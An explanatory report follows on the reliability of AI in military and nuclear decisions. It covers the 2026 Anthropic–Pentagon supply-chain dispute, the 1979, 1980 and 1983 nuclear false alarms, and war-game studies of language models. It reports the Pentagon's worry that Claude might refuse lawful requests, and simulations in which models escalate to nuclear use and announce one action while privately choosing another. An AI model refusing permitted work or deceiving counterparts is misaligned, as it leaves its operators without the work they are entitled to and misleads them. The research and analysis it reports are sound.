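On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He issued the formal designation on 3 March. Amodei said the label had never before been applied to an American company.

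Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. In California, on 26 March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system, and she found no sign that Anthropic was an adversary. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had emailed Amodei about a draft contract and written "I think we are very close here".

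The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit heard the other case and in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the matter. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the second statute does not require a bad motive. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent, which argued that the law does not cover "a contractor's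 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Both rulings therefore remain in effect. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, but the appeal ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

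Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

### The Pentagon's own argument about reliability

The Pentagon also called Claude unreliable, but it meant that the model might refuse to work. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also worried that the model could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Four days later, according to Defense One, he said on a podcast that he feared troops would become too dependent on a single tool that a rogue developer could poison.

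The evidence in the California case weakens much of this. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot see the requests, alter the model or switch it off. The model does not change on its own, and any new version must pass tests by the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers before use. The government did not rebut these points. It conceded that the technology itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

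The appeals court was more receptive to a narrower version of the worry, that Claude could refuse a lawful request because of restrictions Anthropic had trained into it, without anyone tampering with it after installation. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a note on the ruling by the law firm Steptoe, the judges accepted evidence of two problems: researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it declined to answer, and the company had told officials that a potential military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

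There is little evidence for that fear, though it is reasonable in principle. The refusals seem to have happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The version built for national security has fewer restrictions. Its monitoring software can record a risk score for a request but cannot block the request.

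Michael said in a sworn declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The record before Lin does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or objected on moral or legal grounds. According to Scientific American, Anthropic denied that its outreach signalled disapproval of any particular operation. Lin treated it as undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

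A test would have been more useful than either anecdote. The Pentagon could give the national-security version several thousand realistic, lawful requests and count the refusals. If it has run such a test, it did not cite the result among the reasons for the designation.

### Target lists and the war in Iran

Anthropic's stated limits did not cover compiling targeting lists, the use that most worried one of its own officials. The official told Defense One that the company had not validated Claude as reliable for this task and had no way of knowing how the military was using its tools. Company officials learned only afterwards that the military had used the tools to plan the raid into Venezuela on 3 January. The court record likewise shows that the limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

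The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon kept using Claude to support its operations. Claude reportedly ranked targets in Maven, which was compatible with Anthropic's two restrictions as long as a person approved each strike.

Critics can fairly object that Anthropic drew its line in the wrong place. If Khlaaf is right that people under pressure approve what the software proposes, a company worried about unreliable targeting should have worried about decision support too. The value of human approval depends on how carefully people check. Suppose Claude proposes 100 targets and ten are wrong. An autonomous weapon acting on those proposals would attack all ten wrong targets. Careful reviewers who caught eight of the mistakes would leave two wrongful strikes, but hurried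 ones who caught only one would leave nine. Anthropic could not see how carefully its customer's reviewers checked.

Anthropic had reasons to accept decision support. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. The Pentagon could also have done its own validation. It tests each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks and compares its answers with people's. It is not publicly known whether those tasks included compiling target lists.

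Anthropic could have asked for a third limit, barring the use of Claude to build target lists until the Pentagon had tested it on that task and shared the results. Neither Amodei's statement nor the court's account of the negotiations mentions such a proposal. The omission makes Anthropic's refusal look less consistent, but it doesn't undermine the warning about autonomous weapons, since a model too unreliable to propose targets to a reviewer is certainly too unreliable to attack them alone.

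### Who should judge a lawful use

The administration's main reply was about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". At the 24 February meeting, he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

The strongest evidence for his view comes from a negotiating session on 4 December 2025. Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but no commander would want to phone a supplier during an attack. Writing for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and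 turn down its business.

The two sides largely agree that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Amodei said it had that right and promised to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) opens by stating that the case is not about forcing the Pentagon to do business with the company. Lin also noted that the Pentagon was free to pick another vendor. Ending the contract would have settled who decides how the military uses AI, so the designation was not needed for that purpose.

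The Pentagon also said it wanted neither of the forbidden uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was so, the limits would have restricted it little in practice. But Parnell and Amodei probably meant different things by "surveillance". Amodei's example was buying data, which is legal, so a contract allowing any lawful use would permit it.

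Legality also doesn't establish reliability, because the law of war sets no maximum error rate for software. Two models with very different error rates could both be lawful to use, and a commander choosing between them would need to know how often each one is wrong. The developer may know more about those error rates than the government's lawyers, even if the government makes the final decision.

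By November, Michael was describing the restrictions more broadly than the documents do. He told CNBC that Anthropic would not allow its software to be used for "battlefield management applications" or weapons development. Lin's account of the negotiations lists only two limits, on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, and Amodei's statement includes operational planning among Claude's existing military uses. Michael was partly right about weapons development, since autonomous weapons are one kind of weapon.

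### What other developers accepted

Hegseth's order of 9 January applied to every AI supplier, so companies that signed contracts afterwards presumably accepted the clause on lawful use. Accepting it would show only that Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose chatbots are on GenAI.mil, left the government to decide whether those chatbots are fit for autonomous weapons, not that the companies consider them fit.

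OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that The Information, a technology news site, published. His opinion is weak evidence about how well the safeguard works, because he was contrasting Anthropic's integrity with that of a rival that had just won business Anthropic had lost. A safeguard inside the model might prevent some misuse that a contract cannot, but it could also cause the refusals that the Pentagon feared from Claude.

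Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate among the people who best understand the technology. They were defending the freedom to raise such concerns, not confirming that Claude is too unreliable for weapons.

### Whether the warning was marketing

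Michael's memorandum accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its "own public relations", and Hegseth called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling". The suspicion has some basis. Anthropic markets itself as safety-conscious, and a public dispute with the Pentagon advertised that to customers and recruits. Warning that a product is not yet ready for weapons also implies that it is powerful enough to be ready soon. Amodei's offer of joint research could have led to more work for the company.

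Amodei told Michael about the reliability problem in private emails before he refused in public, which counts against the idea that the argument was invented for publicity. The refusal also put Anthropic's revenue at risk. The company estimated that the full set of government measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic was seeking relief in court when it gave that estimate, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also recorded that more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with worries about the measures.

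Investors were not put off for long. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. This does not show that the refusal helped the company financially, because Claude's commercial success could explain the valuation. The company also could not have known in February how investors would react nine months later.

Anthropic's warning could be both sincere and profitable, but its motive matters less than whether others can check the claim. Anthropic published no test results on autonomous weapons with its refusal.

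### What a developer's testimony adds

Outside critics of Maven and Lavender have had to rely on leaks, old test scores and officials' remarks, whereas a developer has trained its model and seen kinds of error in testing that never become public. Amodei drew on this knowledge when he told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail. His admission is more credible than the same claim from a campaigner or a competitor because it went against his company's immediate commercial interest.

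Anthropic's position supports only part of the unreliability argument. The company knows a good deal about the model's errors but almost nothing about the conditions in which soldiers use it, because it cannot see their requests. It therefore has no special insight into whether officers catch mistakes in a list of targets. Evidence from Gaza and from experiments with soldiers is more useful on that question, and the Pentagon's own records would be better still.

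Hegseth's remark that other vendors had raised no concerns is weak evidence that their models are more reliable than Claude. A supplier that doubts its model has a commercial reason to keep quiet, and after February 2026 it could also expect that speaking out might lose it far more than one contract.

The Pentagon could get information about reliability without giving any company a veto by requiring every supplier to disclose, before a contract begins, which military tasks it has tested, how often the model was wrong and which uses it considers unvalidated. Such a rule may meet resistance, partly because the government could no longer claim that nobody had warned it.

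## Nuclear warning: false alarms and the promise of human control

A rule requiring suppliers to disclose their models' error rates would be hard to satisfy in nuclear warning, because the real record consists only of false alarms. Historians know in some detail what failed in three of them and how people discovered the failure.

### How American officers checked a warning

In 1979 the United States watched for missiles with two kinds of sensor. Satellites looked for the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars tracked the missile some minutes later. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, call this double check a critical feature of the design. Sunlight might cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor, and the rising moon caused one in a radar in 1960, but hardly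 anything except a real missile would set off both.

The sensor data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers sent the results to the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and to two Pentagon command centres. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon centres, so officers there could compare it with NORAD's results.

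Officers assessed a possible attack in up to three stages. First, duty officers held a missile display conference. If they could not rule out a threat, senior commanders joined a threat assessment conference. The third stage, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, but nobody had convened one by October 1980. A missile fired from Soviet territory would arrive in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast would arrive much sooner.

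### November 1979: a test attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack, intended for testing, appeared on NORAD's live warning display, and the system automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. In an explanation for President Jimmy Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, defence secretary Harold Brown wrote that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way and that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell the warning was false.

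Within a minute, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, a threat assessment conference concluded that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, which may be the time until NORAD formally declared that no attack was under way.

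Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president on board. These details come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. According to Brown, nobody activated any nuclear-armed aircraft.

Six minutes was quick for a conference of senior officers, but it would have been slow in a real submarine attack. The Archive reports that the coastal radars of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes' warning of submarine-launched missiles. Satellites had since improved on that, but officers could still have spent much of their time deciding whether the warning was real.

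After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused the false alarm, although newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The Air Force then moved testing to a separate facility at a cost of $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress. Separating testing should prevent a repeat whatever the cause was.

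Brown told Carter that the episode was reassuring on the whole because the design "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". But the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

### June 1980: a faulty circuit

Less than seven months later, the screens were wrong again. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, gives a timeline. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, the command had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Later the display showed 2,020 missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false report, a Pentagon screen showed 200, then 220, land-based missiles as having already landed. NORAD's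 own screen never showed any missiles.

NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending filler messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent integrated circuit in the device that prepared these messages replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random.

Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no launches, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and each command post was receiving different numbers. Even so, it took 33 minutes to end the alert. Hart and Goldwater describe "an air of confusion" after everyone agreed the data were false, and they doubt whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began amid stray data.

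Engineers then added software to catch the error. On 6 June, the error recurred while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault. The new software did not catch it immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer. Later changes included a new format for the filler messages and a screen showing NORAD what it was sending to others. In most circumstances, the duty officer at the Strategic Air Command now had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

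Hart and Goldwater write that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war, since starting the bombers' engines only protects the planes and an attack would require many further steps. The GAO auditors write that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". The senators are right about the American procedures, but they do not consider how the alert might have looked from Moscow. When journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might react to American bombers preparing for take-off, an unnamed official could only say that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist cited by the Archive, thinks the same errors could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

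The alerts had further weakened Brown's confidence in the computers, but he also told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one.

### September 1983: five missiles that were not there

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from new Soviet warning satellites. An alarm reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that ground radars could give Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes to decide, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30.

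Forden and colleagues think that sunlight caused the alarm. The satellite was viewing Montana's missile fields from a very low angle, with the sun directly behind them. High clouds could have acted like mirrors, reflecting enough infrared light to resemble a rocket's exhaust. This is their reconstruction, not an official finding. However, the Soviet Union apparently dedicated another satellite the following year to watching the same fields from a different angle, which fits their explanation.

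Petrov had no independent evidence at first, because the radars could not have detected real missiles until roughly half of the 30 minutes had passed. He reasoned that the United States would begin a nuclear war with a huge attack, not five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* recounts that the radars later detected nothing unusual. Petrov told the BBC, in *Stanislav Petrov*, that if he had reported an attack to his superiors, "nobody would have said a word against it".

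Popular accounts often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, which may overstate his power over events. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the Soviet General Staff automatically, since Petrov later said its officers had called him for more information. They also find it unclear who had authority to launch at the time. A confident report from Petrov would have made a launch more likely, but others would still have had to act on it.

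Petrov also had fewer ways to check the alarm than the American officers did. Podvig (1994) writes that reliable warning needs at least two sets of detectors that use different physical principles, and that the Soviet Union never completed its radar network and so depended more heavily on its satellites. That night Petrov relied on his own reasoning to judge the alarm. His reasoning could have failed, because a real attack that opened with five missiles aimed at command posts would also have looked to him like a malfunction.

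### Why an accurate system can still be wrong almost every time

An officer who sees an alarm needs to know how likely it is that an attack is under way. As with the fighters in the imaginary town, this depends on the base rate of attacks as well as the system's accuracy.

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. The warning system never misses an attack, and it raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Over a billion days there would be 1,000 attacks, each with a correct alarm, and about 100,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be right about 1,000 times in 101,000, or 1% of the time. As a formula, with *p* for the chance of an attack and *f* for the false alarm rate:

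chance that an alarm is right = *p* ÷ (*p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

These numbers are only illustrations, as nobody knows the real chance of an attack. The table varies both of them.

| False alarm rate | If the daily chance of attack is one in a million | If it is one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 peaceful day in 10,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | more than 99.9% |

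Better technology can help a great deal. If software reduced false alarms from one day in 10,000 to one in a million, an alarm in quiet times would be right half the time instead of 1% of the time. The right-hand column, which might represent a severe crisis, is more worrying because an alarm is far more believable there, even though the machine is no more accurate. With the least accurate system, about one alarm in 11 would still be false, and nobody should start a nuclear war on those odds. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, when states hold exercises and move missiles.

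The American record suggests that one false alarm in 27 years is optimistic. Hart and Goldwater count 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate a possible threat to North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. That is about two a week, and none of them concerned an attack. Only four events in those 18 months, or about one every 137 days, led to a threat assessment conference. They were the failures of 9 November and 3 June, a falling rocket body, and a Soviet training launch with an unusual path. If the daily chance of an attack was one in a million, about one threat assessment conference in 7,300 would have concerned a real attack.

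A second sensor improves the odds that an alarm is real far more than a modest gain in accuracy would. If satellites and radars each gave a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and their errors were independent, both would give one on the same day only about once in 100 million days. An alarm from both would then be right 99% of the time, even in a quiet period. But if each sensor detects 99% of attacks, the two together confirm only about 98%, and waiting for the radar takes minutes.

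The calculation also depends on the errors being independent. In June 1980 the sensors worked, but the equipment that passed on their results did not. Software that combined satellite and radar data into a single verdict could create a similar weak point, because one mistake would affect both sources. Officers would still need to see the separate readings, which in 1980 exposed the faulty circuit.

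Petrov's reasoning fits the same arithmetic. Suppose the chance of an attack that night was one in a thousand and the chance of a false alarm was one in 10,000. An alarm would then be 91% likely to be right. But if only 1% of real attacks would begin with about five missiles, while half of all false alarms would report about that many, the chance that a five-missile alarm was real falls to about 17%. Petrov had no figures like these, but he did treat the small size of the reported attack as evidence of a false alarm.

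### Training a system for an attack nobody has seen

Developers have no real attack to train an AI warning system on, but states have recorded many missile tests and space launches. A model trained on these recordings could probably do part of the task, such as telling a rocket from a forest fire. American satellites in 1980 already compared each new signal with earlier signals from Soviet missiles. Developers also have decades of data on clouds, reflections and other natural causes of false alarms.

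Training a model to tell an attack from other launches is much harder. The developers would have to simulate attacks, and a simulation includes only what its designers think an enemy would do. If every simulated attack involved hundreds of missiles, the model might dismiss a small real one, just as Petrov might have. It might also mistake a false alarm for an attack. The data that reached NORAD's screens in November 1979 came from a simulated attack, so a model trained on similar simulations might well have classified it as real.

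A low false alarm rate is also hard to verify by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system raises false alarms on no more than one day in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. Running the system on old recordings would be faster, but recordings contain only conditions that have already occurred, so they can lack a rare alignment of sun, cloud and satellite that would cause a false alarm.

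Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, add that a model's good average performance does not reveal which cases it will get wrong. Researchers who deliberately look for inputs that fool such models have found mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. A developer therefore could not honestly quote an error rate for real attacks. This does not prove that AI would do worse than the older software, which also failed in ways its designers had not foreseen.

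### Where AI could enter

States could use AI in intelligence, warning, communications and advice to leaders. The three false alarms are evidence about warning and communications, where the errors arose, but they provide little evidence about intelligence and advice, which depend on judging an enemy's intentions. Language models sometimes choose to escalate in simulated crises, which would matter most in these last two uses.

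According to Amoroso and colleagues, the major nuclear powers seem to agree that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but have not ruled out using AI to detect launches, spot preparations or select a response.

### The case for AI in nuclear command

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists on deterrence, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that faster and stealthier weapons could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders. They suggested that the United States might need an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces itself, using responses chosen in advance. An enemy would then have less hope of winning by striking first and killing the leadership.

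The name comes from a Soviet system, also known as Perimeter. According to the Archive, it could launch a semi-automatic strike under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. The Soviet designers kept people in the process, since a few officers in a deep bunker would still have had to act. The system was meant for use after nuclear explosions had begun, and it is much easier to register explosions with sensors than to predict an attack with software from distant signals.

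The unreliability argument applies strongly to a dead hand of the kind proposed in 2019, because it would remove the people who recognised the errors of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and the harm from a false positive could not be greater. Supporters could answer that a system that fails to respond may also invite an attack. That concern is real, but it depends on an adversary doubting the existing forces, including submarine missiles that could survive a first strike.

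General Anthony Cotton, who headed US Strategic Command, made a more modest case in 2024, saying that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the US, Chinese and Russian militaries are all racing to add AI to nuclear command systems, and that the Pentagon calls the expected benefit in a crisis "decision advantage". If software can interpret sensor data in seconds, leaders will have more of the 30 minutes to think.

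In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and security, weighs the benefits and drawbacks of AI. He treats nuclear operations as a collection of different tasks and holds that AI may be worthwhile for some but not others. The false alarms fit this approach. In June 1980, a program that predicted circuit failures could have helped, and a mistaken prediction would have led only to an unnecessary repair. If a program had been recommending retaliation, the same faulty circuit could have caused a catastrophe.

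### Whether AI would give leaders more time

Amoroso and colleagues call the promise of extra time an illusion. Because one rare false positive could lead to a nuclear strike, people would have to check the software's output, which also takes time. The check takes longer if they cannot see why the software produced that output.

Whether software gives leaders more time depends on how long its verdict takes to check. Suppose officers need six minutes to assess a warning, as in November 1979. If the software reached a verdict in one minute and checking it took three, leaders would gain two minutes. If checking took six, they would lose one. Skipping the check would save five minutes, but the decision would then rest entirely on the software. The West Point cadets who seldom accepted wrong advice had a guide to compare it with, but a president would have nothing similar unless the military kept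 the raw sensor readings in view.

Amoroso and colleagues' conclusion is too general, though, because software can also speed up the check. In June 1980 officers found the error by comparing NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data. A simple program could have made that comparison at once and displayed a notice that no sensor had detected a launch, without needing to learn what an attack looks like. Such a tool is safest if it only raises doubts about a warning and never cancels one, since a program that wrongly suppressed a real alarm would cause the disaster Brown feared.

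Time pressure also depends on policy. The Arms Control Association writes that American and Russian leaders both retain the option to retaliate before they have confirmed a nuclear attack. It cites a 1995 incident in which a weather rocket launched off Norway appeared on Russian radars to be the start of an American attack, and President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated his mobile nuclear command system. Kimball wants states to abandon postures that call for prompt retaliation. A president who planned to wait for confirmation would gain more time than any software could provide. Defenders of prompt launch reply that land-based missiles could be destroyed in their silos while the president waited. They value faster warning for that reason, so the argument about AI is partly an old argument about whether to launch before the enemy's missiles land.

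### What governments have promised

Governments have responded to the prospect of AI in nuclear command mostly by promising human control. The main commitments from 2022 to 2025 vary in scope.

| Commitment | What people will control | Warning information |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A person stays in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use | Requires human involvement, but sets no standard for accuracy |
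| British defence AI policy, 2022 | Human political control of nuclear weapons at all times | Not addressed |
| Joint US, British and French paper, 2022 | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Same gap as the US review |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not addressed |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Positive human action to carry out the president's decisions | Protects the checking of orders, but not the accuracy of warnings |
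| UN General Assembly resolution, late 2025 | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that include AI | Covers the wider system, but is not binding |

The American review and the joint paper refer to "informing" decisions, so some promises of human control extend beyond the launch order. A president advised by an unsupervised program would breach them. But an officer who passed on the program's conclusion after a quick look would arguably satisfy them, and neither document specifies how much the officer must be able to check.

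The Biden-Xi understanding was the first time the United States and China jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It included no means of verification, and Biden left office two months later. It is also easy to keep, since leaders are unlikely to want to give that decision away. The UN resolution went further, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

A government could have kept most of these promises in June 1980 and still launched by mistake. If the Strategic Air Command's screen had been the only source of information and the president had believed it, a person would have followed the proper procedure and made the decision on the basis of random 2s. People prevented that because they had sensor readings that did not pass through the faulty equipment. The promises secure a person's authority to decide but barely address whether that person has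 separate evidence.

Defenders of human control can point out that people recognised the error in all three cases, which counts against the claim that supervisors never catch a machine's mistakes. But a failure would probably have left nobody to study it, so only successes could be studied. The American officers also had advantages that AI could remove, because they could see the raw readings and the errors looked wrong. A generative model that summarised the intelligence would be more likely to produce a coherent false account than an obvious error such as a count that jumped from two missiles to 200.

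### Where matters stood in late 2026

In September 2026 Kimball described the principle of keeping a human in the loop as a growing international consensus. He considers it necessary but insufficient, because states have no agreed definitions, rules or ways to hold one another to account, and have not held sustained talks on how each would apply it. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired in February. In July a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome against reckless use of AI in nuclear operations.

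His proposals go beyond the launch decision. He wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, allow independent audits, and discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A state could adopt some measures about information on its own, such as keeping satellites and radars reporting to commanders by separate routes, marking every assessment that software produced, and regularly testing whether staff notice planted errors. Rivals could not easily verify any of this, because inspections would expose weaknesses in a state's warning software.

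Kimball hoped that Donald Trump and Xi would begin talks on nuclear risks and AI at their Washington summit that month. Axios reported on 25 September, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, that they had agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI. The United States also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel could help an officer on one side ask whether an alarming signal was a malfunction on the other, but it would not require either government to say what AI does in its own warning system.

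## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Governments that have promised human control over nuclear use could still let a language model advise whoever makes the decision. To find out what such advice might be like, researchers have had models play governments in simulated crises.

In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf models run invented nations in a war game. According to a brief by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), all five escalated in some form and in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The most escalatory model was the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US-China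 crisis that offered no nuclear options. The models were more aggressive than the experts and made different choices when the scenario changed.

### How Payne's game worked

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set three newer models against one another: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. He released the study in February as a preprint, before peer review. He thought earlier simulations were too simple to show how a reputation builds over a long crisis.

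Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One had better technology and more warheads. The other had a larger army and a leader whom the instructions described as unpredictable and willing to take risks. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

Every turn had three phases:

1. **Reflect.** The model assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own skill at forecasting.
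2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next move and stated how confident it was.
3. **Act.** It announced what it intended to do, then privately chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to anticipate the other's move. The models also had to explain how their action fitted their forecast of that move. This produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, although Payne accepts that a model's stated reasons may not be the real cause of its choice.

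The models chose their actions from an escalation ladder of 30 options, an idea Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Each option had a hidden value, from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for a return to pre-crisis positions and 100 for all-out conventional war, to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher rung gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also gave any action at 125 or above a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally moving up one to three rungs, and only the side that suffered the accident knew it was unintended.

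### Threats, tactical strikes and strategic strikes

Payne separates four levels of nuclear action, which press accounts have often confused. Signalling covers alerts and displays. Tactical use means firing a nuclear weapon at a military target. A strategic threat is a threat to destroy cities, and strategic war is carrying out that threat. The table shows how often players reached each level or a higher one. Each model appears 14 times, because a game that a model plays against itself counts twice.

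| Level reached | At least one side, 21 games | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use (450 or above) | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat (850 or above) | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic war (1,000) | 3 occurrences | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only one of the three strategic attacks was a model's own choice, made by Gemini on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions warned of an imminent enemy first strike. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 (a final warning) and 725 (a series of tactical strikes), and the accident rule raised both to 1,000. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* nevertheless reported in its headline that the models "launched strategic strikes three times". The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear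 signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) was also confusing, because it attached the 95% to signalling while the text below gave the same figure for tactical use.

Even the 95% may overstate how often weapons were fired. Threats against cities rank above tactical strikes on the ladder, so a game in which a model threatened cities without launching a tactical strike would apparently count as tactical use. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games and no strike followed, weapons were fired in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%, which is still very high.

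The threats seldom worked. Opponents backed down after 25% of nuclear moves, and after 18% of moves at 450 or above. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

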